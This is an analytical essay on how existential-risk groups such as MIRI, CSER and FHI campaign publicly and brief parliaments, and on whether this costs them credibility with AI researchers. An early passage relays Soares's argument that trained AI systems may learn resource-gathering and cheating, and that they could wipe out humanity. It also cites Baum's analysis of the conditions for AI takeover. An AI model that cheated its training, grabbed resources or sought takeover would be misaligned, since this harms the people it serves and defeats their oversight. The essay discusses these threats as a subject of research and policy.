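# Public and parliamentary outreach by existential-risk research groups, and its effect on scientific credibility

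## Who studies existential risk and whom they try to persuade

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse that people survive but civilisation never recovers from. Scientists have voiced concern about such outcomes since the atomic bomb, but the organised study of them is young, and a handful of small institutes did most of the early work. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp describe the field's aims as identifying possible catastrophes, tracing their causes and working out their ethical implications. Cremer and Kemp, who have criticised the field's methods, want scholars to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to make the field's judgements more democratic.

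The institutes study pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. AI is unusual because the people who most need persuading include the scientists who build it. The main concern about AI is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a system, though several leading companies are trying to.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI could wipe out humanity in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame. In his account, developers train an AI system on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and the system picks up whatever tendencies help to solve them, including gathering resources and cheating. A system far more capable than people could wipe them out by competing for the same resources,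 even if it didn't hate them. Soares thinks current systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that people will get no second chance once a system can succeed.

Many people reject the idea that AI could end humanity. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance at zero. Researchers in the field also disagree about the risk. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and has studied AI takeover since 2011, writes on his website that an imminent takeover by language models is unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty" (Baum, 2026). He relies partly on his 2024 paper, which found that the models of the time fell short of all seven conditions it set out for a takeover, but models have advanced a great deal since.

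### The research groups

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 with three years' funding, and it lasted nineteen years. In an insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) reports that FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years and around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument about existential risk from AI to a wide readership, began as one chapter of a planned book on existential risk and grew into a book of its own.

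FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In its closing statement, quoted by the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute described "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. Both explanations come from the institute's side, and Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues neglected university politics. But he does not list publicity among the causes, so FHI's closure is poor evidence that outreach destroys a research group.

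The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge is the surviving university centre. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set it up in 2012. According to CSER's *About us*, they meant to use a fraction of Cambridge's intellectual resources and "of the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence". Since 2023 CSER has been part of a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

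Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, in 2000 under a different name. Its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025), describes two decades of mostly technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, followed by a turn to raising the alarm after about 2022. The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the institute's position, and they insist that they are not exaggerating for effect. For 2026, MIRI projected spending about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that includes most of its policy work. It still supports a small amount of technical work.

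Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonpartisan American think tank, in 2011. It was largest in 2021–2022, when it had five people. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that he was the only core member left and had considered disbanding it. He was still publishing under its name in the summer of 2026.

According to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, among them Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, and its work includes grantmaking, education and advocacy at the United Nations, in Washington and in Brussels. Future of Life Institute's *About us* says that FLI began with volunteers and now has more than 20 staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking. FLI funds a good deal of research, but it is closer to a foundation with a campaigning arm than to a laboratory.

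The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2022, is the youngest of the six. It does technical research and tries to draw more scientists into the subject. It remains active, and in December 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, attacked a new CAIS paper on removing any grounds for AI systems to claim rights.

Existential-risk research groups were small for most of their history. An early survey of the field by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, listed FHI and MIRI as the largest, at about $1.1 million a year each. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025.

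Unlike the research groups, ControlAI and PauseAI exist to change policy. Both started in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators individually and asks them to back binding limits on superintelligence. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands, organises volunteers and street protests for an international pause. Neither has a research reputation to protect in the way a Cambridge centre does. The distinction between research and campaign groups has become less clear, though, since MIRI now calls for a global halt and advertises a protest march in its newsletter.

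### Three audiences

Outreach here means any effort by a research group to inform or persuade people outside its own field. Its three audiences are the general public, legislators and AI researchers. CSER groups its own work similarly. In an early 2019 report to its management board, it listed advice to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation under policy, and articles on the BBC's website with over 1.5 million views under public engagement. Among its expert workshops, it listed one at a major AI conference that drew more than 20 papers on AI safety.

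Members of the public can vote, protest, give money and make a subject hard for politicians to ignore. Baum puts great weight on this influence. He credits citizens' campaigns of the 1980s with advancing nuclear arms control and helping to end the Cold War, and he points to local opposition to data centres, which is already hurting AI companies. Such causal claims are hard to check. Baum also cites opposition to nuclear power as a case where citizens mobilised for the wrong thing.

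Legislators can pass binding rules, fund research and press their governments to negotiate. They are the most important audience for anyone who shares Soares's view, because Soares proposes a political remedy that no laboratory can arrange by itself. Training a leading AI model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so the United States and China could in principle track those chips much as governments track fissile material.

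AI researchers, mainly machine-learning (ML) researchers working on systems that learn from data, decide what to build and how carefully to build it. They can work on safety, refuse a project or leave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). That autumn, MIRI cited his resignation, along with calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, as signs that a global conversation had begun.

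Researchers also have an indirect power that the other audiences lack, because voters and MPs cannot easily judge whether superintelligence is plausible and will ask what the experts think. If leading AI researchers broadly agree that the danger is real, that agreement is the groups' best argument, but a minister has a strong reason to do nothing if those researchers are unconcerned.

### Informing, advocating and lobbying

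A researcher who meets an MP may inform, advocate or lobby. Explaining why some scientists fear losing control of advanced AI is informing. Asking the MP to support an international halt is advocacy, meaning outreach that seeks support for a particular policy. Asking the MP to vote a certain way on a clause of a bill is lobbying in the narrow sense used in American tax law. A short conversation can include all three, but their legal consequences differ.

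In the United States, donors can claim a tax deduction for gifts to a section 501(c)(3) charity, but the charity may lobby only as a minor part of its activities and may never back a candidate. MIRI has this status, and GCRI operates under a sponsor that has it. A call for a global halt that names no bill may fall outside the legal definition of lobbying and so not count towards the limit. A section 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors cannot claim the deduction.

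Under English law, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if the change serves its charitable aims. An organisation that exists to change the law cannot be a charity, and no charity may support a political party. These limits apply to CSER because it is part of the University of Cambridge, which is a charity. A campaign group can avoid them by operating as an ordinary non-profit company. Neither has to join Britain's statutory lobbying register, which covers only consultants who lobby ministers and senior officials for paying clients.

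Informal rules probably constrain a university centre more than the law does. Sandberg recalls that in the early years FHI's researchers felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, sometimes on topics they thought less relevant, because grants and appointment panels required it. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. A campaign group has no appointment panel to satisfy and no academic colleagues nearby who will notice when it overstates a claim.

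Baum used to work roughly on the principle that a research group should inform officials and leave advocacy to others, and now regrets it. Baum argues that politically neutral advice to officials cuts ordinary citizens out of policymaking and leaves nobody to push back when the officials go wrong. Baum wants experts to help citizens organise. The argument is based on American politics and comes from someone whose own institute had shrunk to one person. Baum also does not address how AI researchers would view an expert who took this advice, but does identify a drawback of neutrality that arguments for it tend to leave out.

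### How outsiders reach the UK Parliament

FHI, CSER and ControlAI are all British, and three routes into Parliament matter for their work.

A select committee is a formal committee of the House of Commons or the House of Lords. Most Commons select committees examine the work of a particular government department. A committee opens an inquiry, invites written evidence from anyone, questions chosen witnesses in public and publishes a report. The government normally replies to a Commons report within two months. It can reject every recommendation, but it has to give its reasons on the record.

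An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers who share an interest in one subject. It has no formal powers. An outside organisation often provides the secretariat and may choose the speakers and draft the reports. Cambridge students mentored by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) set up the APPG for Future Generations.

A backbencher, meaning a member with no post in the government or the opposition's leadership team, can also propose an amendment to a bill, if it falls within the bill's subject. In the Commons, the Speaker or a committee chair chooses which amendments to debate, and a government with a majority rarely loses the vote. Many backbenchers expect to lose and only want to make a minister state a position. The Lords will debate any amendment that is in order and defeat governments far more often, though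 the Commons can reverse the result.

### Two kinds of credibility

Public credibility is how far lay people regard a scientist or group as competent and honest. Peer credibility is how far other scientists, here mainly AI researchers, take the group's claims seriously. One can rise while the other falls. Sandberg mentions a British newspaper headline in which an "Oxford boffin" warned that AI could end the human species. A casual reader may trust the warning because of the university's name, while an ML researcher may decide that the researcher quoted prefers attention to science.

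FHI had a similar gap, although what it had from the public was interest, which is weaker than trust. The public was so easy to interest that staff worried about too much media exposure and the misunderstandings it caused. AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences. Sandberg does not say that the press coverage caused this doubt. The practitioners may have found the arguments weak, or too remote from the systems they were building.

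In 2017, some supporters of existential-risk research warned that popular and political campaigning would alienate the scientists whose agreement the research groups needed. If they were right, a bestseller or a friendly committee hearing can also hurt the groups, because the public and legislators will eventually ask AI researchers whether the groups' claims are true.

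## Two accounts of what public campaigning does to expert support

The most detailed version of that warning came from a donor who writes under the name Larks. Every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks reviewed the work of AI safety organisations to help other donors decide whom to fund. The 2017 review included a causal argument against taking AI policy to the public, which Larks repeated with light edits through 2021. Groups that now campaign, such as MIRI, hold a nearly opposite view of how policy gets made.

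### Larks's argument

According to Larks, ministers and civil servants write policy on technical subjects, while outside experts and interest groups advise and lobby them. Larks argues that, except on issues where the general population has strong views, the experts matter so much that no useful AI policy will pass without a consensus among them. By experts, Larks means people like the top ML researchers at Google, Carnegie Mellon and the Chinese company Baidu.

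A campaign to regulate those researchers' work will look hostile to them. They may lump it together with ignorant opposition to genetically modified (GM) food or nuclear power, and the debate could split into two camps, as it did over climate change. Researchers who come to see safety law as a nuisance to endure or evade will be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily. Larks thought this would be an especially bad trade because the regulations might not work. Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general population is "probably negative in expectation", meaning that on average it does more harm than good.

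Larks wanted safety researchers to persuade their colleagues through good technical work instead. Interesting problems would draw people into the field, solutions would bring it prestige, and the prestige would draw in more people. Eventually enough AI researchers would care about safety to choose safer methods without being told to. The plan had no role for politicians or voters, and Larks conceded that it had weak spots, including China.

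In the 2017 review, Larks applied the argument to CSER, which had presented to the House of Lords and was working on a publicity project that Larks declined to name. Larks was not optimistic about the project, reasoning that most paths to success depended on mainstream ML researchers and that "popular" efforts could damage the field's credibility with them. Larks viewed CSER's outreach to China more favourably, thinking that the centre's several native Mandarin speakers could matter.

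Larks offered all this as an impression, without measuring the effects of outreach. In the reviews, Larks judged organisations by their papers, partly because papers are easier to measure and partly because nobody could say who deserved credit for the growing interest in AI safety.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about who makes technical policy was reasonable in 2017, when few voters had any opinion on advanced AI. But AI has since become the kind of issue for which Larks made an exception. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that technology companies and investors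 prepared to put up to $200 million into the 2026 US elections through two political funds. Experts still matter, but they are no longer the only people with influence over AI policy.

The claim that useful policy needs expert consensus is harder to test, because the result depends on what counts as "useful". Europe stopped approving new GM crops for several years from the late 1990s, although most scientists in the field saw no special danger in them. Public opposition also helped to stop nuclear power in several countries against the advice of most nuclear engineers. So campaigns can win laws without expert support. Larks would presumably call these bad laws, in which case they don't refute the claim, but anyone who wants to test it has to say beforehand what a useful law would look like. Even if consensus is necessary, it is far from sufficient. Climate scientists have agreed about the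 basic problem for decades, and governments have still done much less than those scientists advise.

California offers a closer test. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Leading researchers publicly disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, supported it, while a third, Yann LeCun, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, then asked a group of experts for advice, with Li as one of its leaders. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, mostly about transparency, that drew on the group's report. The legislature passed SB 1047 despite the split among researchers, but Newsom signed a law only after consulting experts, which is roughly what Larks would predict. However, the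 industry's heavy lobbying against SB 1047 explains the veto at least as well.

Larks supplied the best counterexample on hostility. Nuclear scientists are relatively content with strict safety rules, and Larks noted that many of the people who first raised the alarm about nuclear power were scientists themselves. If that is the reason, researchers react largely to who is campaigning, and a campaign led by prominent AI researchers should do far less damage than one led by outsiders. ControlAI seems to have drawn the same lesson, since the statement it asks British parliamentarians to support opens with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. Larks later came to like the nuclear example less, adding in the 2020 review that regulation had more or less ended progress in nuclear power, which greatly harmed the climate.

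The argument persuaded some people in the field. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint agreed that broad outreach on AI policy was probably harmful at that point because it could turn AI researchers into adversaries, though he thought direct contact with policymakers was helpful. He offered no new evidence on the effects of outreach. He also called Larks's alternative to campaigning, a plan for growing the field, "completely wrong", arguing that a field that uses prestige to attract people fills up with noise and makes deep work harder.

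The weakest premise in Larks's argument is that researchers who resent safety law will take less care voluntarily. Larks gave no evidence for it, and the opposite is also plausible. A company that spends three extra months testing a model loses ground to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. Its researchers may resent the rule and still find it easier to argue for caution at work. Compliance can also turn into box-ticking, as Larks feared. Nobody could have observed in 2017 which effect was larger, because there was hardly any AI safety law.

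### The case for campaigning

Campaigners start from the premise that elected policymakers want to please their constituents. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI reasons that regulation therefore becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, urges the movement to take up worries that voters already have, such as lost jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Legislators also listen to each other. García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, found that the work became easier after the first 40 or 50 had signed up, because they began introducing their colleagues.

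Campaigners also think that cautious experts mislead people by keeping quiet. MIRI claims that many staff at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public, and it asks anyone who has kept quiet about the danger to speak up. A legislator who hears no alarm from experts has good reason to think they aren't alarmed. The best support for this is indirect. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, a district office director asked Mass_Driver for material explaining what a data centre was. Those offices had heard very little from anyone, but it is unclear whether they had taken the silence as reassurance.

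There is also a moral argument for public campaigning. Superintelligence would affect everybody, so a handful of companies and scientists have no right to decide the matter among themselves, even if they would decide wisely. Baum makes a related complaint that neutral expert advice cuts citizens out of policymaking. Findings about credibility cannot refute this argument, and someone who accepts it may regard some loss of standing among scientists as acceptable.

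The last part of the case is urgency. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, in time. The institute had also become relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Larks's plan requires many years of patiently writing papers, and MIRI doesn't think there is that much time.

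MIRI contradicts Larks most directly on how many experts a campaign needs. It doesn't expect to win over a supermajority of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and it doesn't believe it has to. It hopes to convince some policy advisers, particularly those with a national security background, and it wants very technical readers to hold its arguments to a high standard. Several people urged MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. MIRI considered this and refused because it thought only the full message could produce laws as drastic as the ones it wants. It accepted that officials might discount its views or stop inviting it for a while.

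This was a bet, and MIRI admitted that it could hardly measure how well its media channels worked. It made growing its communications team a major aim for 2024, and by the end of that year it had a book on the way (MIRI, 2024). Its projected spending for 2024, $5.6 million, was near the bottom of its range for the previous five years, so it was mostly moving money from one kind of work to another. Its newsletter now advertises a march, which is a change from May 2024, when MIRI ruled out putting resources into protests, though some of its staff attended them as individuals.

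### Three researchers for every advocate

Mass_Driver's series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), bases its case for campaigning on staffing. Mass_Driver argues that good policy ideas need people to promote them and get them enacted, but that the United States has about three AI governance researchers for every advocate. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, Mass_Driver counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, excluding technical safety researchers, government employees and Mass_Driver's own ten-person organisation. Because some researchers also brief officials, Mass_Driver recalculated the ratio as if all researchers spent a tenth of their time doing so, at half a professional's effectiveness, and it was still near three to one.

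Mass_Driver thinks it should be the other way round, and compares AI governance research to surveying on a building site. One full-time surveyor among a thousand builders easily earns a salary by making everyone else more efficient, but on a site with two workers, surveying full time wastes half the workforce. In Mass_Driver's view, people already understand that AI developers have bad incentives, and too few people are working to change them. Mass_Driver writes the value of the whole effort as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy, so better ideas achieve almost nothing if P is close to zero.

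The count is a useful rough estimate, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion, because a ratio of job titles doesn't measure how much good the next researcher or advocate would do. Mass_Driver also had an interest in the answer, since the series opened partly as a fundraiser for the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that most of the big AI safety donors had turned down. Finally, advocacy can raise P while losing the support of AI researchers. That loss was Larks's main worry, and Q × P doesn't include it.

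García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more people and money, but isn't much interested in the exact ratio. British parliamentarians typically have two to five staff and no time to look for technical papers, so research alone seldom reaches them. That seems right, and Larks could accept it. So somebody has to talk to legislators, but a few well-briefed experts could do that without a public campaign.

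### What each side can answer

Campaigners can reply to Larks that the industry is already lobbying. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 at four companies: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. Most of these companies also lobby on many issues other than AI, so the figure exaggerates the imbalance, but the imbalance is still large. If research groups stay out of politics, officials will hear mainly from the interests that Larks mentioned alongside the experts. Campaigners can add that persuading individual researchers changes little while their employers are racing each other.

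Larks's side has a good answer, because polls suggest that public support is much easier to win than to use. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, but recent federal policy in the United States has removed obstacles for the industry instead of adding safeguards. People who tell pollsters they want rules may still vote on the cost of living. Emails from constituents may help, since García Martínez reports that they made the issue more pressing for British MPs. But a government that decides to act will still ask experts to work out the details, and resentful experts could do a lot of harm at that stage.

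Campaigners also risk being wrong about timing. If they convince the public that catastrophe is close and ten uneventful years follow, they will lose the trust of voters and scientists, and may use up political will that a later campaign needs. Some critics also worry that warnings advertise AI's power to people who want it.

Both sides worry about passing ineffective laws. MIRI expects ordinary political bargaining to turn most AI bills into ineffective compromises, and Larks expected regulation without expert support to be useless or harmful. MIRI wants legislators to understand the danger well enough to refuse to compromise, whereas Larks wanted to win the experts' support before anyone drafted a bill.

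### Who has changed their mind

Larks stopped writing the reviews after 2021. A note in *All of Larks's Comments + Replies* attributes this mainly to lack of time, conflicts of interest and the arrival of large donors, which had made small donors less important. It does not list outreach as a reason. In January 2025, however, Larks published *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan to put all the leading AI companies on one schedule for training, evaluating and getting approval for new models. Companies that complied would get access to the market. The plan is based on the view that a rush to superintelligence would by default end in catastrophe.

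This is a big shift for someone who had warned that pushing directly for policy would probably hinder expert consensus. In the comments, Larks agreed that political will was a big issue, but had heard people say they didn't know what to push for and wanted to offer a concrete system that would hurt every constituency less than a total pause. Larks also remained sceptical of regulators' competence. Larks has therefore changed position on proposing regulation, but much less clearly on campaigning for it. The plan is designed to spare everyone's interests, including the companies', which fits the earlier worry about making enemies. Larks also posted it on a forum for people who already care about AI safety, which is very different from taking it to voters.

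Others have moved further. In 2023 MIRI ranked policy first among its objectives, communications second and research third, and Baum has also turned towards advocacy. There has been some movement the other way, and at least one person who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause now thinks it came too early. None of these people changed their minds because they had measured how campaigning affects ML researchers' opinions. MIRI changed because of its forecasts about alignment and governments. These changes reflect how urgent the problem came to seem, and they are very little evidence of whether Larks was right about credibility.

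### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 55% of leading AI researchers support some policy, and legislators' readiness to pass it is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A public campaign annoys some researchers and impresses legislators, so researcher support falls to 45% and readiness rises to 0.4. Whether the campaign helped depends on how researcher support and legislators' readiness combine.

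| How expert support and readiness combine | Chance of policy before | Chance of policy after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority expert support is a precondition | 0.2 | 0 |
| The two multiply | 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 |

The campaign has eliminated the policy's chances if legislators will act only when most experts support it, but has raised them by more than half if the likelihood of action is proportional to expert support. Two people could therefore agree on how the campaign affected researchers and legislators and still disagree about whether to run it.

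If policy requires a majority of researchers, the starting point matters a great deal. Had support fallen from 65% to 55%, the same campaign would have doubled the chance of policy. Had support started at 45%, the chance would already have been zero. If researcher support and readiness multiply instead, the doubling of readiness means the campaign raises the chance of policy unless researcher support falls by half or more, to 27.5% or below. The real relationship is probably somewhere between these two rules, since a minister with the support of 45% of experts is in a weaker position than one with 55% but still has some chance of success. The example also assumes that Larks is right that campaigning lowers researcher support. A campaign that led researchers to take the subject more seriously would help under either rule.

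If there is time, both rules favour winning over the researchers before campaigning. Much of MIRI's case therefore depends on its forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Somebody who expects it in three years may see no point in protecting the experts' goodwill, but there is little reason to risk that goodwill now if superintelligence is thirty years away.

No survey can settle when superintelligence will arrive or whether the public is owed a say in it. But evidence can test several other links in the two arguments:

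- Whether campaigning lowers AI researchers' opinion of the campaigners, and whether it also makes them less likely to believe the claim. A researcher can find a protest embarrassing and still think the risk is real.
- Whether researchers react differently to a campaign led by other AI scientists.
- How many leading researchers already support the groups' claims and policies. A majority that is only just there is much easier to lose than a large one.
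- Whether legislators who hear about AI from voters and colleagues go on to change policy, or only express concern.
- Whether legislators take experts' silence as a sign that they are unworried.
- Whether laws passed over researchers' objections turn out weaker than laws they helped to write.
- Whether researchers who work under safety rules take fewer precautions of their own.

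## Advising the UK Parliament through evidence and all-party groups

Larks was mainly worried about campaigns aimed at the general public, but CSER has mostly tried to influence British policy by advising people who already have some power. A researcher publishes a paper and sends a version of it to a select committee as written evidence. The committee may cite it, and may turn one of its ideas into a recommendation. The government may then promise to act, and officials may eventually change what they do. Evidence can fail at any of these steps, so citations and meetings alone don't show that it changed policy.

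The APPG for Future Generations is the best case to examine because its staff wrote unusually candid reports on what it had achieved, and one staff member checked the reports' findings years later.

### From student paper to parliamentary group

The group grew out of a research project by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, members of a Cambridge student society that CSER had helped to set up. Their 2018 paper, *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, compared official bodies that represent future people in six countries. The more powerful bodies had not lasted. Israel's commissioner could in effect veto legislation, but parliament let the post lapse after one five-year term. Hungary's commissioner took more than 200 substantive legal cases a year, but the office lost most of its powers within about four years. Finland's parliamentary Committee for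 the Future, which has almost no formal power, has existed since 1993.

Jones and colleagues concluded that a British body should start weak, and an all-party parliamentary group is about as weak as a parliamentary body can be. They admitted that a body weak enough for politicians to tolerate may be too weak to protect anyone. They also wanted the body to have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from new technology, because only the Israeli body had been told to look at technological risks.

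The group registered in October 2017, before the paper came out in a journal, and launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018. According to CSER (2018), Cambridge students ran the secretariat, which CSER hosted. CSER's co-founder Martin Rees, a member of the House of Lords, was one of the group's first officers (CSER, 2017). For the first year or so, the group held an event roughly every three months, and few parliamentarians came.

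Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over as paid staff of the APPG on Future Generations in March 2019, and its list of MPs and peers grew from 23 then to 100 by January 2021. In the *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (2020, posted as weeatquince), Hilton says the staff mostly find speakers, book rooms and write material for parliamentarians, who make the speeches themselves. The staff drafted speaking notes for the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse and helped her to win a debate on global security.

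Joining an APPG requires nothing further of a parliamentarian, so the growth in membership from 23 to 100 overstates the group's support. Attendance and engagement are better measures. *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Natasha Brian and Hilton, 2021) reports that a typical event in 2021 drew 13 parliamentarians and that staff considered seven MPs highly engaged. The membership was at least balanced, with 38 Labour members and 29 Conservatives in June 2021.

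The group was cheap to run. It cost £63,500 over the 13 months to June 2021, which paid for about 1.7 full-time staff. The money came from charitable funders interested in existential risk. By June 2022 the group had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum. Brian and Hilton insist that it was not a lobby group, since it offered impartial support to any parliamentarian who cared about the future. But they also estimate that staff spent 35% of their time on campaigns, so the group did a good deal of advocacy as well as providing information.

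### A Lords committee and a promise from the government

In 2020 Rees, with the support of 16 other members of the APPG, asked the House of Lords to set up a one-year committee on how Britain prepares for extreme risks, and the Lords agreed. Hilton thought the committee would probably not have existed without this request, because nobody else was asking for an inquiry that went beyond pandemics. Covid-19 must have helped a great deal too, since it had just shown peers the consequences of poor preparation.

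In February 2021 the group launched a paper by Hilton and Baylon, both research affiliates of CSER, on what Covid-19 had revealed about British risk management. The paper drew on interviews with twelve civil servants, and Hilton reused much of it in a submission to the committee. *Written evidence (RSK0092)* argued that the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential ranking of threats to the country, gave too little attention to risks that are unlikely but very damaging, or whose likelihood is hard to estimate. CSER also submitted written evidence, and two of its staff appeared as witnesses, one on biosecurity and one on technology.

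The House of Lords committee received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), called the risk assessment biased against unlikely, high-impact risks and not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it. Hilton had made a similar argument. Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report in the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), but that wording committed them to little.

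CSER gave evidence to the committee and also had ties to two of its twelve listed members. They were Rees, who had asked for the committee, and Des Browne, whom CSER lists as a research affiliate. This was not improper, but it makes the committee's agreement weaker evidence that CSER's arguments persuade people with no ties to it.

The government had already made a more specific promise in March 2021, when it undertook "to review our approach to risk assessment" in the Integrated Review, its overall plan for security, defence and foreign policy. Hilton had some evidence of a connection to this promise. Cabinet Office staff had emailed in November 2020 to say that they would review the method, and the Deputy National Security Adviser later wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review.

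### Scoring a policy success

A thank-you letter shows that someone read the paper. It doesn't show that the paper changed the decision. The group's staff tried to deal with this by giving each claimed success three scores:

- **Impact level** is low, medium or high, according to how far the change advances the organisation's own long-term goals. It doesn't judge whether those goals are good.
- **Attribution** is the organisation's share of all the meaningful work that outsiders did to bring the change about. The shares of all the organisations involved add up to 100%.
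- **Counterfactual** is the probability that the change would not have happened without the organisation.

An organisation's share of the work can be very different from its counterfactual score. If ten organisations each take one step, and the change needs all ten steps, each might claim 10% of the work but a counterfactual score of 100%.

Brian and Hilton scored the promised review of risk assessment as high impact, with 85% attribution and 67% counterfactual. They gave themselves most of the credit because they knew of only one other paper that suggested such a review, and had no reason to think it had interested officials much. Before writing their paper, they would have put the chance of a review happening anyway below 10%, which implies a counterfactual score above 90%. But the government agreed so easily that they began to suspect it had already been planning something similar, so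 they raised that chance to about a third.

This reasoning is sensible, and the report is honest in not treating the easy win as proof of skill. To estimate what their money achieved, a donor should multiply the value of the change by the 67%. The 85% only describes how credit is divided among outsiders, so multiplying by it as well would discount the same achievement twice.

The staff also claimed a second success that year, a plan by the Scottish government to appoint a Future Generations Commissioner, with a counterfactual score of 95%. Both successes were still only promises. The staff put the cost of a major policy success at about £35,000. Adding the two probabilities gives 1.62 expected successes for £63,500, or about £39,000 each, so allowing for the counterfactual raises the estimate only slightly. The low salaries the staff accepted make a bigger difference. Hilton estimated that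 the first 15 months, which cost £38,000, would have cost about £80,000 if the two of them had been paid what they could earn elsewhere.

The scores are people's guesses about their own work, and nobody can check them against what would have happened in 2021 without the APPG. They are still more useful than a list of meetings, because readers can see which specific scores they disagree with.

### What was left by 2025

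Hilton disputed them in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), also posted under the username weeatquince. Hilton checked what had become of each promise and rescored it.

| Claimed success | Score in 2021 | Score in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of UK risk assessment (with the Lords committee in the 2025 score) | High impact, 85% attribution, 67% counterfactual | Medium impact, 50% attribution, 67% counterfactual |
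| Plan for a Scottish commissioner | Medium impact, 95% attribution, 95% counterfactual | Low impact, 45% attribution, 95% counterfactual |

British risk assessment had improved somewhat. The public version was more detailed. As the group's paper had recommended, the government looked at some risks over five years instead of two and relied less on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each threat. But the public register still left out AI risk and very unlikely catastrophes such as supervolcanoes, although the government discussed AI in other documents and funded AI safety research. Rules on spending for long-term resilience hadn't changed, and a 2023 promise to invite outside experts to challenge the assessment seemed to have produced nothing. Hilton called the overall change incremental, but added that some improvements might be hidden from the public.

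Scotland had consulted on the idea of a commissioner and received mixed answers. Hilton thought it somewhat unlikely that one would ever be appointed.

Attribution fell in both cases mainly because other organisations had kept up the pressure after 2021. That was good for the policies, which Hilton had feared would fade without the group's own follow-up. But the unchanged 95% for Scotland is hard to believe, because Scottish charities were already pressing for sustainable development and were probably the reason the governing party dropped "future generations" from the title of its proposed law. They might well have produced some version of the policy themselves.

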